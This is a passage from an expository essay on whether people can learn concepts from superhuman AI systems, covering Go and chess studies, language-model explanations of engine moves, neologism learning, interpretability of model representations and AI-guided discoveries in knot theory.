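The test should also include positions that resemble the prototypes but where the natural move is best. In a position like the bishop puzzle, for instance, the pawn on h6 might make no difference because Black can defend in another way. A player who understands the concept should see that it doesn't apply, but one who has only learned to distrust natural moves will go wrong, and would do worse on these positions than before the teaching. The original puzzles can't show this difference, because AlphaZero's idea was the right answer in every one.

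Suppose that a general lesson about surprising moves raises scores from 25% to 35%, and learning the specific concept raises them to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 47% at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 260 answers on studied concepts and 260 on unstudied ones. If each player solved eight puzzles of each kind, the study would need about 33 players, and probably more, because answers from one player are not independent.

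The 33 players shouldn't need to be world champions, who would be very hard to recruit in that number. Less famous grandmasters could take part if they also did badly on the puzzles at first. But Schut and colleagues chose champions because such concepts may be learnable only by the very best players, so a failure with other players would not prove that champions would fail. A success would be more informative, and a second test a month later would show whether the learning lasted.

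The researchers also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the teaching phase and see how it replies. This could help answer what players will most often ask about a solution, which is what was wrong with the move they wanted to play. In the bishop puzzle, the answer is the placement of a single pawn, which a player who sees only AlphaZero's preferred line could easily miss.

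If players improved equally on the concepts they studied and the ones they didn't, they would have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. Players may be able to learn that from its games, without anyone looking inside the network.

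## What players learned from superhuman programs by studying their moves

Players can learn from a program by replaying its games, copying its moves and checking what it would have played in their own games, all without looking inside its network. Mathematicians can similarly learn from a machine by reading its proofs. If this already teaches people most of what they can learn, searching the network for concepts adds little. The grandmaster experiment should therefore be judged against what players learn from this kind of study.

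The best evidence comes from Go, where programs quickly went from weaker than professionals to far stronger. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. They learn to play a move called a "shoulder hit" on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo's famous 37th move was a shoulder hit on the fifth. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, David Silver of the AlphaGo team describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, then replaced some of them with its own. Silver says that professionals now study the new sequences and play them in top competitions. He helped to build the program, so he is not a neutral source, but large collections of games confirm that professional play changed.

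### Better moves in real games

Leela, the first superhuman Go program that anyone could use, came out in 2017. (It is a different program from the Leela that plays chess.) *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares professional games from before and after Leela's release, using 749,190 moves by 1,241 players in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019.

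A program estimated the player's probability of winning after each move they played and after its own best move. If the best move gives 52% and the player's move gives 49%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 2.47 points before the release and shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%, afterwards. Professionals can't use programs during a match, so the players themselves must have improved.

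Choi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from making fewer serious errors (moves that lost at least 10 points) and from making the worst error in each game smaller. Players of every level improved, but younger and less skilled professionals improved most. The players also chose the program's first choice more often, as we would expect if they were copying it.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) covered a much longer period in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They rated 5.8 million decisions from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each decision, the superhuman program KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns, and the researchers compared the win rate of the player's move with that of the best alternative. Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

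The timing supports the idea that the programs caused this. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the agreement between human moves and those of a program like AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017, when such a program became public. AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol had already been public since March 2016, so players may have learned more from being able to analyze any position with a program than from watching one play.

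*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in Go. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. This makes a general trend in Go a less likely explanation for the improvement, although the soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

### Did novelty make the difference?

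Shin and colleagues argue that the programs encouraged players to explore unfamiliar moves, and that this may have improved their decisions. In every game, they identified the first move that produced a sequence found in no earlier game. This "novel move" came earlier in the game after superhuman AI arrived. The table shows their regression estimates of how average move quality changed, with the quality of moves other than the novel move before superhuman AI set to zero.

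| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points on this index, nearly twice as much as other moves. Before AI, players who left the known sequences usually played a worse move, but afterwards novel moves were only slightly worse on average.

This doesn't show that novelty caused much of the overall improvement. Shin and colleagues examined 60 moves in each game, and only one of them is the novel move, so the extra improvement in novel moves accounts for only about 1% of the average gain. Novelty could still have contributed indirectly if unfamiliar openings led players to think harder about later moves, but the regression doesn't test that.

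### Memorised moves and transferable understanding

A player can copy a move in a situation where a program has already shown it, but a player who has learned the concept behind the move can also find it in new situations and tell when it would be wrong. Good play alone doesn't show whether a player has learned the concept or only copied the move. Ciancarini and Pareschi's review of 84 groups of chess studies, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), likewise does not treat strong moves as sufficient evidence of planning.

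Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain their results. First, they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's best choice. The remaining moves had also improved, although players could not have got these by memorising the best move. (They could have got some of them by memorising a good second choice, or the favourite move of a different program.)

They then looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so nobody could have memorised the best reply to the whole position. Players' moves still improved from move 21 to move 50, as well as in the opening. They also improved just after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

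Together, these results make it very unlikely that players only memorised long sequences from the start of the game. They don't rule out copying within one part of the board. For example, a player can use a memorised corner sequence at move 25 even if the rest of the board is new. A stricter test would use only positions where the stones around the move also form a new pattern.

Even so, a player who knows many corner sequences has to choose one that suits the rest of the board. If players got better at that choice, they learned something more general than the sequences. The gain after move 20 probably includes some learning of this kind, but the published tests don't show how much.

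### Complexity beyond the opening

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "strategic tension" over the first 200 moves of professional games played from 1980 to 2026. Strategic tension is how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other.

They represent each position as a network of groups of connected stones and contested areas. Two groups or areas have a strong link if they are close together and an extra stone placed at random tends to change KataGo's forecast of who will control both. The formula also accounts for how vulnerable the stones are and how large the areas are. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If two groups have a link of strength 3, the tension is 3. Adding a second, separate pair with the same link leaves it at 3. But if three groups all have links of strength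 3 with each other, it rises to 6. High tension means that a player can't easily settle one part of the board without affecting others.

Go professionals since 2016 have played with more tension than those of 2000 to 2015, and nearly as much as Leela Zero, a superhuman program. Tension falls as amateurs get stronger, so we wouldn't expect a general rise in skill to produce this increase. Beginners create a lot of tension by crowding their stones into local fights, while modern professionals seem to leave more of the board unsettled on purpose.

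The title says that AI taught them this, but the evidence for that is weaker. Tension began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still weaker than professionals. Its peak in 2016–2019 is consistent with an effect of AlphaGo, but the study has no comparison group of players without access to programs. The linear trend that Cerioli and colleagues fit to the whole period can't isolate AlphaGo's effect either. A memorised opening could also create tension that lasts well into the middle of the game.

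More tension also doesn't necessarily mean better play. In games that were still undecided, modern professionals made a serious error on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament programs. The human error rate approached 15% late in the game. Players may have learned to enter complicated positions without fully learning to handle them.

### Why the effect is harder to see in chess

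Chess players had computers long before those computers were superhuman. Gaessler and Piezunka studied that period in *Training with AI* (2023), using the gap between Western Europe, where players had access to chess computers from 1977, and the Soviet Union, where they had access only from 1989. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, the computers helped players who had started out weaker and had few opportunities to train. These machines could not beat the best players and served mainly as practice partners. A player can therefore improve by training with a computer without learning anything new to strong players.

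Bilalić and colleagues looked for an effect of AlphaZero and its successors on elite players. They took the 20 highest-rated players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 players under 20 and the top 20 over 65, and compared more than 11.6 million decisions by them and their opponents with the choices of a modern version of Stockfish. They left out the first ten moves of every game because players at this level know them by heart. This removes much of the memorised play but not all, since top players often prepare more than ten moves deep.

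The best players improved gradually over the four decades, with no jump when neural network programs arrived. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when strong programs and large collections of games became available on home computers.

One likely reason for the difference from Go is that chess players already had superhuman programs to learn from. Before AlphaZero, the best chess programs were rated around 3050, about 200 points above the best humans, and the new programs improved on that by fewer than 30 points. The data also end too soon for a firm conclusion. The open-source version of AlphaZero's method appeared in 2018, and the data stop in 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted tournaments.

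Magnus Carlsen, world champion at the time, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that his style had become very different. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, often giving up material for more active pieces. Schut and colleagues similarly see a lower weight on material in AlphaZero. If Carlsen learned this from AlphaZero, he learned it from the games and published analysis, without concept vectors.

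Yet Carlsen's accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was no higher than at his earlier peak in 2012–2013. He may have gained little from the new style, or average accuracy may be a poor way to detect the gain. A sacrifice can make a position harder for both players. If his opponent makes more mistakes as a result, Carlsen's results can improve while his accuracy stays the same. An idea that matters in only one position in a hundred will also barely change an average over all moves.

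### More knowledge and less variety

Players who all study the same program may start to play alike. Choi, Kang, Kim and Kim argue in *The Dual Edges of AI* (PNAS Nexus, 2025) that AI advances knowledge while reducing diversity. Cerioli and colleagues cite the article as evidence that players exposed to AI have converged on fewer patterns.

The variety of openings can fall even as novelty rises. Suppose professionals used to choose among several openings, each with a long record of games, and then most of them switched to one new opening that a program prefers. Variety would fall. But few earlier games contain the new opening, so players would soon reach sequences that nobody has played before, and measured novelty would rise.

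Entropy is one measure of variety, and it is higher when players spread their choices more evenly over more options. If 100 games are divided equally among four openings, the entropy is 2 bits. If 85 of them use one opening and the other three get five games each, it is about 0.85 bits. McGrath and colleagues found that the entropy of White's first move rose from 0.33 bits in recorded games between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the 20th century. An entropy of 1.87 bits is equivalent to a little under four equally popular moves. AlphaZero's first-move entropy fell during training from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86, but this was still higher than the human figure. Studying a program therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, as long as players study the range of moves it considers and don't only copy its top choice.

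Go players tend to copy opening moves that are already popular, according to work discussed in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*. Chess players tend to avoid popular lines, partly because their opponents have prepared those best. The opening a program plays most often may therefore stay dominant for longer in Go than in chess.

A loss of variety could also make a program's mistakes harder to notice. Cerioli and colleagues point out that neural Go programs can systematically misjudge certain arrangements of stones. If all professionals learned to evaluate positions from such programs, they might misjudge the same arrangements, and few players would be left to test those judgments by playing differently.

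### Which concept did they learn?

The Go studies cover hundreds of thousands or millions of decisions from real games, compared with 52 puzzles in each phase of the grandmaster experiment. Unlike that experiment, they also follow players for years. This is strong evidence that people can learn from a superhuman program and use what they learned without its help.

The average quality of players' moves can't identify what they learned. It would rise in much the same way whether they had memorised better corner sequences, stopped making certain errors, or acquired a new concept of when a local fight can wait. By contrast, Schut and colleagues knew which concept vector each puzzle came from but had too few answers.

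Researchers could combine the two approaches by extracting concept vectors from an open Go program such as KataGo, finding positions in professional games that strongly exhibit each concept, and checking whether players chose the corresponding moves more often after 2017. They would need to compare these positions with others of similar difficulty to separate learning of the concept from general improvement. They should also exclude local patterns that players could have copied. If players had improved on a concept, they would probably have learned it from ordinary study. The concepts worth trying to teach would be those on which players had not improved.

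## Describing a concept that has no human name

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters through examples alone. But a few examples can fit many different concepts, and the players had no statement of the concept to check against a new position. Other researchers have proposed using language to convey a concept, by writing it as a short rule, coining a word for it, or letting a model teach it in conversation.

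### Concepts as short rules

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) looks for ideas that explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each idea, called a motif, is written as a short program that returns True or False for any position. A simple motif is "the player to move is ahead in material." A motif doesn't need a name, so in principle it could define a concept that no player has thought of.

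Press and Golubev first tested the explanations that language models give when asked directly. They took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish to play out several continuations of its best move, which kept a modest advantage, and of a weaker move, which did not. Each model saw four positions from each move's continuations and proposed motifs that should be true of those from the best move and false of those from the weaker one. The researchers then tried the motifs on 24 new positions: eight from the best move, eight from the weaker move, and eight "nearby negatives", where the player starts with the best move but later loses the advantage.

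Nearby negatives look a lot like the good positions, so they expose rules that rely on irrelevant details. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the good positions from those after the weaker move, but it is also true of a nearby negative. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups, so a motif that gets every nearby negative wrong scores 0, even if it gets the other two groups completely right.

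Most of the models' motifs depended on surface features of this kind. One from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

Press and Golubev then gave the same models a procedure called BinProp. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif, and a program measures how often it is true in 100,000 positions that favour the player to move and in 100,000 that favour the opponent. For example, the motif "being ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the first set and 5.5% of the second, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it multiplies each motif's gap by how well the motif fits the positions that follow the move and its alternative, then picks the motifs with the highest results.

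| Model | Score when asked directly | Score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.079 | 0.235 |

BinProp helped every model, but the scores are hard to interpret. A rule that answered at random for each position would average about 0.35, which is higher than any model scored. Real motifs score lower because the positions in a test share most of their pieces, so a motif often gives the same answer for all of them and scores 0. A complicated rule whose answers vary more could therefore score higher without being more insightful. Press and Golubev have some evidence that the score tracks chess knowledge, since sets of motifs with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often when used to evaluate positions.

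Fifteen titled players also judged which of two explanations from the same model was better. They chose BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so there may be no real preference. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped anyone play better.

For finding new concepts, the ranking is a bigger problem. It multiplies a motif's gap by the share of relevant positions the motif fits, which favours broad, familiar ideas over rare ones. A motif with a gap of 56 points that fits only half of the positions gets 0.28, while one with a gap of 5 points that fits them all gets 0.05. An idea like AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 would probably be rare. Most models came up with material advantage and the bishop pair, but a few motifs are less familiar. One from Opus 5 is true if the share of legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves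 is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. This resembles what players call a cramped position, but it isn't quite the same.

BinProp also doesn't use the engine's internals. Press and Golubev point out that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's reasoning. To describe a concept vector, researchers could ask a language model for rules that distinguish prototypes of the concept from similar positions that are not prototypes. A short rule that did this accurately would describe the concept, whether or not the concept had a name.

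### Coining a word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. A familiar label can mislead researchers. For example, if they find activity in a network that tracks positive and negative feeling and call it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human concept. Using a new word would remind them that the two may differ.

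One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language could do the same job. Hewitt and colleagues agree that it may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. English speakers can form "houseboat" because they have a short word for a house. This is a good reason to coin words, though it doesn't suggest that machine concepts are beyond description. (They also describe the concepts in the grandmaster study as "alien, but learnable", which is more than 52 puzzles in each phase can show.)

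Their method gives the new word to a language model. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a word with its own embedding, put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one response that shows the concept and another that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new embedding, e, and nothing else in the model:

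minimise over e: average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the response with the concept and y⁻ is the one without it. The loss L falls as the model gives y⁺ more probability relative to y⁻. The vector is found from contrasts between preferred and rejected examples, as in the search for chess concepts. But people can use this one in a sentence, and the model behaves exactly as before when they leave it out.

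Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, using a small open model called Gemma. They trained each word on 2,100 examples, then asked the model what the word meant. To check the answer, they put the model's description into the request in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this "plug-in evaluation". The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples that the word or description closes:

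score = (result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour)

| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Description in sentences | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

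Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. They often work nearly as well as the words, although the training included no descriptions. But a high score doesn't mean that a description is right. For example, the description for wrong answers includes an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Following it produces wrong answers, but that's a different behaviour from answering a question incorrectly.

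A low score doesn't mean that a concept can't be described in words. The concept "uses the word 'like' a lot" is easy to put into words, yet the description generated for it closed only 32% of the gap.

Some of the synonyms affect models in ways that people wouldn't expect. Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". In an informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the responses of a Gemini model. Although this use of "lack" is alien, it expresses the familiar concept of brevity.

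Researchers chose those seven concepts, so the results mainly show that people can pass their own concepts to a model. Two other experiments come closer to showing a model passing its concepts to people. In the earlier study, Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma then scored "extremely good" responses, in the new sense, at an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. In the later study, the researchers trained a word for responses that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference response. Gemma produced such a response 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when given five examples.

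The researchers did not test in either case whether people had learned the concept. A word lets people refer to a concept and ask for it, but they still have to find out what it means. The method can't be applied directly to AlphaZero, because its input is a chess position and it has no vocabulary. Someone would have to train the word in a language model, perhaps using AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines as examples.

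### Teaching by conversation

A model that can use language could also do some of the teaching. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model converse with a learner, track what the learner understands, and adapt its explanations. One example is a chess tutor that combines AlphaZero with a language model. It would work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then set puzzles that introduce a new concept at the right level. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters could not do.

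Kim and colleagues propose this without an experiment, but they include a useful test. Suppose a function f determines whether a concept is present in a position x. After the lesson, the learner predicts f(x) for new positions. They would measure understanding by how often the predictions are right.

The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move, which also requires calculation. A player might recognise the concept and still miss the move, or find the move for some other reason. Asking players to predict whether a position contains the concept would test recognition separately from calculation, and researchers could use a concept vector to supply the right answers. Even a short test would be informative, because if half of 20 positions contain the concept, someone guessing will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

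The player could still pass by detecting something that merely tends to occur with the concept, as the language models did with the pawn on d6. The test should therefore also include similar positions that lack the concept.

The main difficulty is making sure that the tutor's explanations are true. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they perform well or badly. A language model attached to AlphaZero would have even less direct access to AlphaZero's reasons. Press and Golubev's results suggest that it might offer surface features instead, even when given the engine's continuations. The method is also hard to evaluate because conversations differ between learners. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners for early tests, but the student network in the chess study shows why success with a machine may not carry over to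 people.

### Locating a representation and saying what it means

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a representation from interpreting it, which researchers often treat as the same achievement. Researchers have identified a representation if they can find it repeatedly, tell when it is active, and change it with predictable effects. Interpreting it means saying in human concepts what it is about.

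In the chess study, Schut and colleagues could locate a concept vector and use it to change the network's play, but they could describe its meaning only loosely.

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that no human concept adequately captures. They propose looking for internal structures that researchers can locate reliably, that affect the model's behaviour, and that cannot be described well with the available methods. All their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One would make distant words in a text more likely to share a certain letter, and they concede that people could describe this effect completely.

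They also argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts in networks because most methods look for familiar concepts. This is a fair point about linear probes, which need human-written labels. The lack of confirmed alien concepts is therefore only weak evidence that they don't exist, though it isn't evidence that they do.

The third requirement in their search is hard to apply, because a description can fail for ordinary reasons. Gemma's new word for using "like" frequently would have met all three requirements if researchers had relied on the generated description. The researchers knew what the word meant only because they had chosen the concept. It is also unclear whether "no adequate human concept" means that people lack the concept now, in which case a grandmaster could learn it, or that they could never acquire it.

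### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with an argument that there are more possible distinctions in a network than people could ever describe. It has the following steps:

1. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be words, mathematics or computer code.
2. Such strings are countable, meaning that one could arrange them all in a single list: a first, a second, a third, and so on.
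3. Each string describes at most one property, so the properties that have descriptions are countable too.
4. A property is any set of a network's internal states, such as all the states in which a certain activation is above 2.
5. If activations can be any real numbers, a network has infinitely many possible states.
6. By Cantor's theorem, the sets of states that one can form from infinitely many states are not countable.
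7. Therefore some properties have no finite description.

The sixth step is the important one. If someone claims to have a complete list of properties, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, we can choose a different state sₙ for each property Pₙ. We can then define a new property that includes each sₙ exactly when Pₙ doesn't. The new property differs from every Pₙ at sₙ, so the list wasn't complete.

The argument is valid, but its fifth step is false of real networks, since computers store activations with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. A network with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties, so three activations that can only be on or off give 8 states and 256 properties. A person could describe any of these properties by listing the states that have it, but in a large network the list would be far too long for anyone to write or read.

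The more serious gap is that a possible property need not be one that a network uses. Almost all of the sets in the argument are arbitrary collections of states that make no difference to anything. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experiments to determine whether trained networks use any property beyond human concepts.

The argument can't show that a network uses an indescribable property. The first step allows descriptions in code, and the network's own weights and code are a finite description of everything it computes. Similarly, most real numbers have no finite description, but every number a calculator can display has one.

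A network might still use a property whose shortest accurate description is too long or complicated for a person to follow. This is a problem of learnability, which counting can't settle. A concept that takes a million lines of code to describe would be as useless to a grandmaster as one with no description.

### How much a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers one way to measure how much of a model's internal activity is close to language. The method is to look for activations that make the model more likely to produce a certain word, immediately or later in the text.

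Let h be the activations at one layer and h_final those at the last layer, from which the model produces its output. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would affect h_final, both at the current word and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging over texts matters because the result from a single text would mix the model's general tendency to mention something with the details of that text. Multiplying new activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. This method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction in activation space to every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as everything one can build by adding together a small number of these directions.

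According to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its own research, the J-space contains only a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. The model uses these concepts. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

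The activity outside the J-space, over nine-tenths of the total, can include concepts that have human names. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have been using information about the language that the replacement didn't change, and "this is Spanish" is easy to put into words. A model can use a familiar concept implicitly, just as a theorem prover might use a mathematical concept without defining it.

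The method can also miss concepts that people have words for, because in its basic form it finds only those that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and some concepts take a phrase to express. The boundary of the J-space depends on how many directions the researchers allow in a combination, a choice that Gurnee and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

Anthropic reports that when it deleted the most active contents of the J-space, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In this model, at least, deliberate reasoning seems to depend heavily on representations that are close to words. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from such reasoning, but it may not be true of AlphaZero. Unlike Claude, AlphaZero did not learn from human text, and nothing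 in its training encouraged it to organise its knowledge around words.

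## What has been recovered from networks trained on mathematics

If researchers find an idea in a network trained on mathematics, they can write it down as an exact definition and try to prove something about it. Chess has no exact language for an idea like AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1, so even a concept vector that works well is hard to explain. Researchers have examined several networks trained on mathematics, and most of what they found was already in textbooks. The best-known exception comes from knot theory. Nenad Tomašev, who worked on it, also co-authored the grandmaster study.

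### Predicting a knot's signature

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a piece of string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone could turn one into the other without cutting the string. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are quantities that do not change when the string moves.

The signature, written σ, is an algebraic invariant of a knot. To calculate it, one takes a surface that has the knot as its edge, makes a symmetric matrix recording how loops on the surface wind around each other, and subtracts the number of negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones. The result is always an even integer.

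Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has a curved geometry called hyperbolic. It has only one such geometry, so anything we measure in it, such as the volume of the space, is an invariant of the knot. Mathematicians knew of very few connections between these geometric invariants and the algebraic ones.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that there were more connections between the geometry and algebra of knots. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict a knot's signature from a large set of geometric measurements. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2, the gap between consecutive possible signatures.

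To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated a score for each one:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's loss on a knot, xᵢ is one of the measurements, and the average is over all knots. A high score means a small change in that measurement has a large effect on the loss. Methods like this, which rate inputs by their influence on the output, are called attribution methods. Three measurements stood out, and a new network given only those three did as well as the original.

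### From three numbers to a theorem

All three numbers describe the region right next to the knot. Its boundary is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. One loop on the torus, the meridian, goes once around the string, and another, the longitude, runs once along the whole length of the knot. Cutting the torus along both loops and laying it flat gives a parallelogram, in which each loop becomes an arrow. The three numbers are the length of the longitude, λ, and the horizontal and vertical parts of the meridian, which mathematicians write together as a complex number μ.

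The researchers plotted the signature against the horizontal part of μ, with colours for λ, and saw a curved relationship. This led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

Re means the real, or horizontal, part. The natural slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. If you start on the meridian and walk along the knot at right angles to the meridian, then by the time you get back to it you have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the natural slope.

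The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, the companion paper that contains the proofs, give two examples:

| Knot | Longitude λ | Meridian μ | Natural slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

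The researchers first conjectured that the volume of the space around the knot limits the gap between the two:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂

Here the constants c₁ and c₂ are the same for every knot. The conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it, including one with all the knots that can be drawn with up to 16 crossings (about 1.7 million). The researchers found counterexamples by constructing knots from braids of a special form.

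The problem appears when three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction and the bundle is given many full twists. Each twist changes the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8, so the gap between them grows by about 1. After 100 twists the gap is around 100, but the volume never exceeds a fixed limit. Knots like this are rare in a random sample, so the problem did not show up in the data.

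The corrected inequality, which they proved, has an extra factor:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume · inj⁻³

The new quantity, inj, is the injectivity radius, roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits around every point of the space (away from the knot) without overlapping itself. Heavy twisting creates a very short closed path, which makes inj small and the right-hand side large. The constant c has to be at least 0.234, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version without inj, which corrects the slope using the short closed paths that link the knot an odd number of times.

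This was new mathematics. It can be used, for example, to find a lower bound on how complicated a surface in four-dimensional space must be if the knot is its edge.

### Whose concept was it?

The network quite likely calculates something close to the natural slope. A straight-line fit that predicts the signature from the slope alone also reaches 78%, and Davies and colleagues conclude that the slope captures everything the network had learned about the signature from the geometry.

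Attribution pointed to three inputs but gave no formula for combining them, so people had to find the slope themselves. They looked at a plot, thought of the ratio λ/μ, saw what it meant geometrically, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) similarly describes the attribution scores as an indirect inference from the network's behaviour and the step from conjecture to theorem as a creative leap.

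A linear probe could help test whether the network had formed the concept of slope before the mathematicians did. The slope isn't a weighted sum of the three inputs, so a probe on the raw inputs should predict it poorly. If a probe on a hidden layer did much better, that would suggest the network had formed it first. But the slope is so closely tied to the signature that any layer good at predicting one will be fairly good at predicting the other.

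The network was also less accurate than existing methods, since it scored 78% and computers can calculate the signature exactly. Mathematicians used it as evidence that a relationship existed, which helped them decide where to look. AlphaZero's concepts, by contrast, are interesting because AlphaZero plays chess better than people do.

*Singularity Formation* (2026) describes a later analysis of the same knot data using Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. These learn a curve for each connection, which makes it easier to turn the network into a formula. Much smaller networks than those in the earlier analysis identified the same measurements with less human effort. A search for relationships without a specified quantity to predict found three, all already known to mathematicians.

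### A pattern in unlabelled graphs

Another case in Davies and colleagues' article, from the mathematics of symmetry, relied more on attribution. It concerns permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. For certain pairs of permutations, one can draw a graph of arrows leading from one to the other, where each arrow represents swapping two objects. Each pair also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which mathematicians need for understanding symmetry but find hard to calculate. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the shape of the graph determines the polynomial, even without labels showing which permutation each point represents.

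The researchers trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graph, and it was reasonably accurate. They then used attribution to select the most influential points in each graph, restored the labels, which the network had never seen, and counted the types of arrow between those points. Swaps involving the first or last object were more common than expected, and swaps of neighbouring objects were less common.

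This surprised the mathematicians, who could see why swaps of neighbours should be special but not why the first and last objects should be. They followed it up and found that every such graph splits naturally into two parts, one of which is a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions), and proved a formula for the polynomial in terms of the two parts. The formula still needs the labels to find the right split. They conjecture that any split of this kind gives the right answer. If they are right, that would settle the old question, and a computer check of about three million graphs found no exception.

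This comes closer to recovering a concept from a network, because the network's behaviour pointed to a distinction that the experts had not expected to matter. But the experts already had the category "swaps involving the first or last object". They noticed the pattern because they had labels to compare with the influential points, so the method would have missed a pattern that matched none of their categories.

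### Rival accounts of a tiny network

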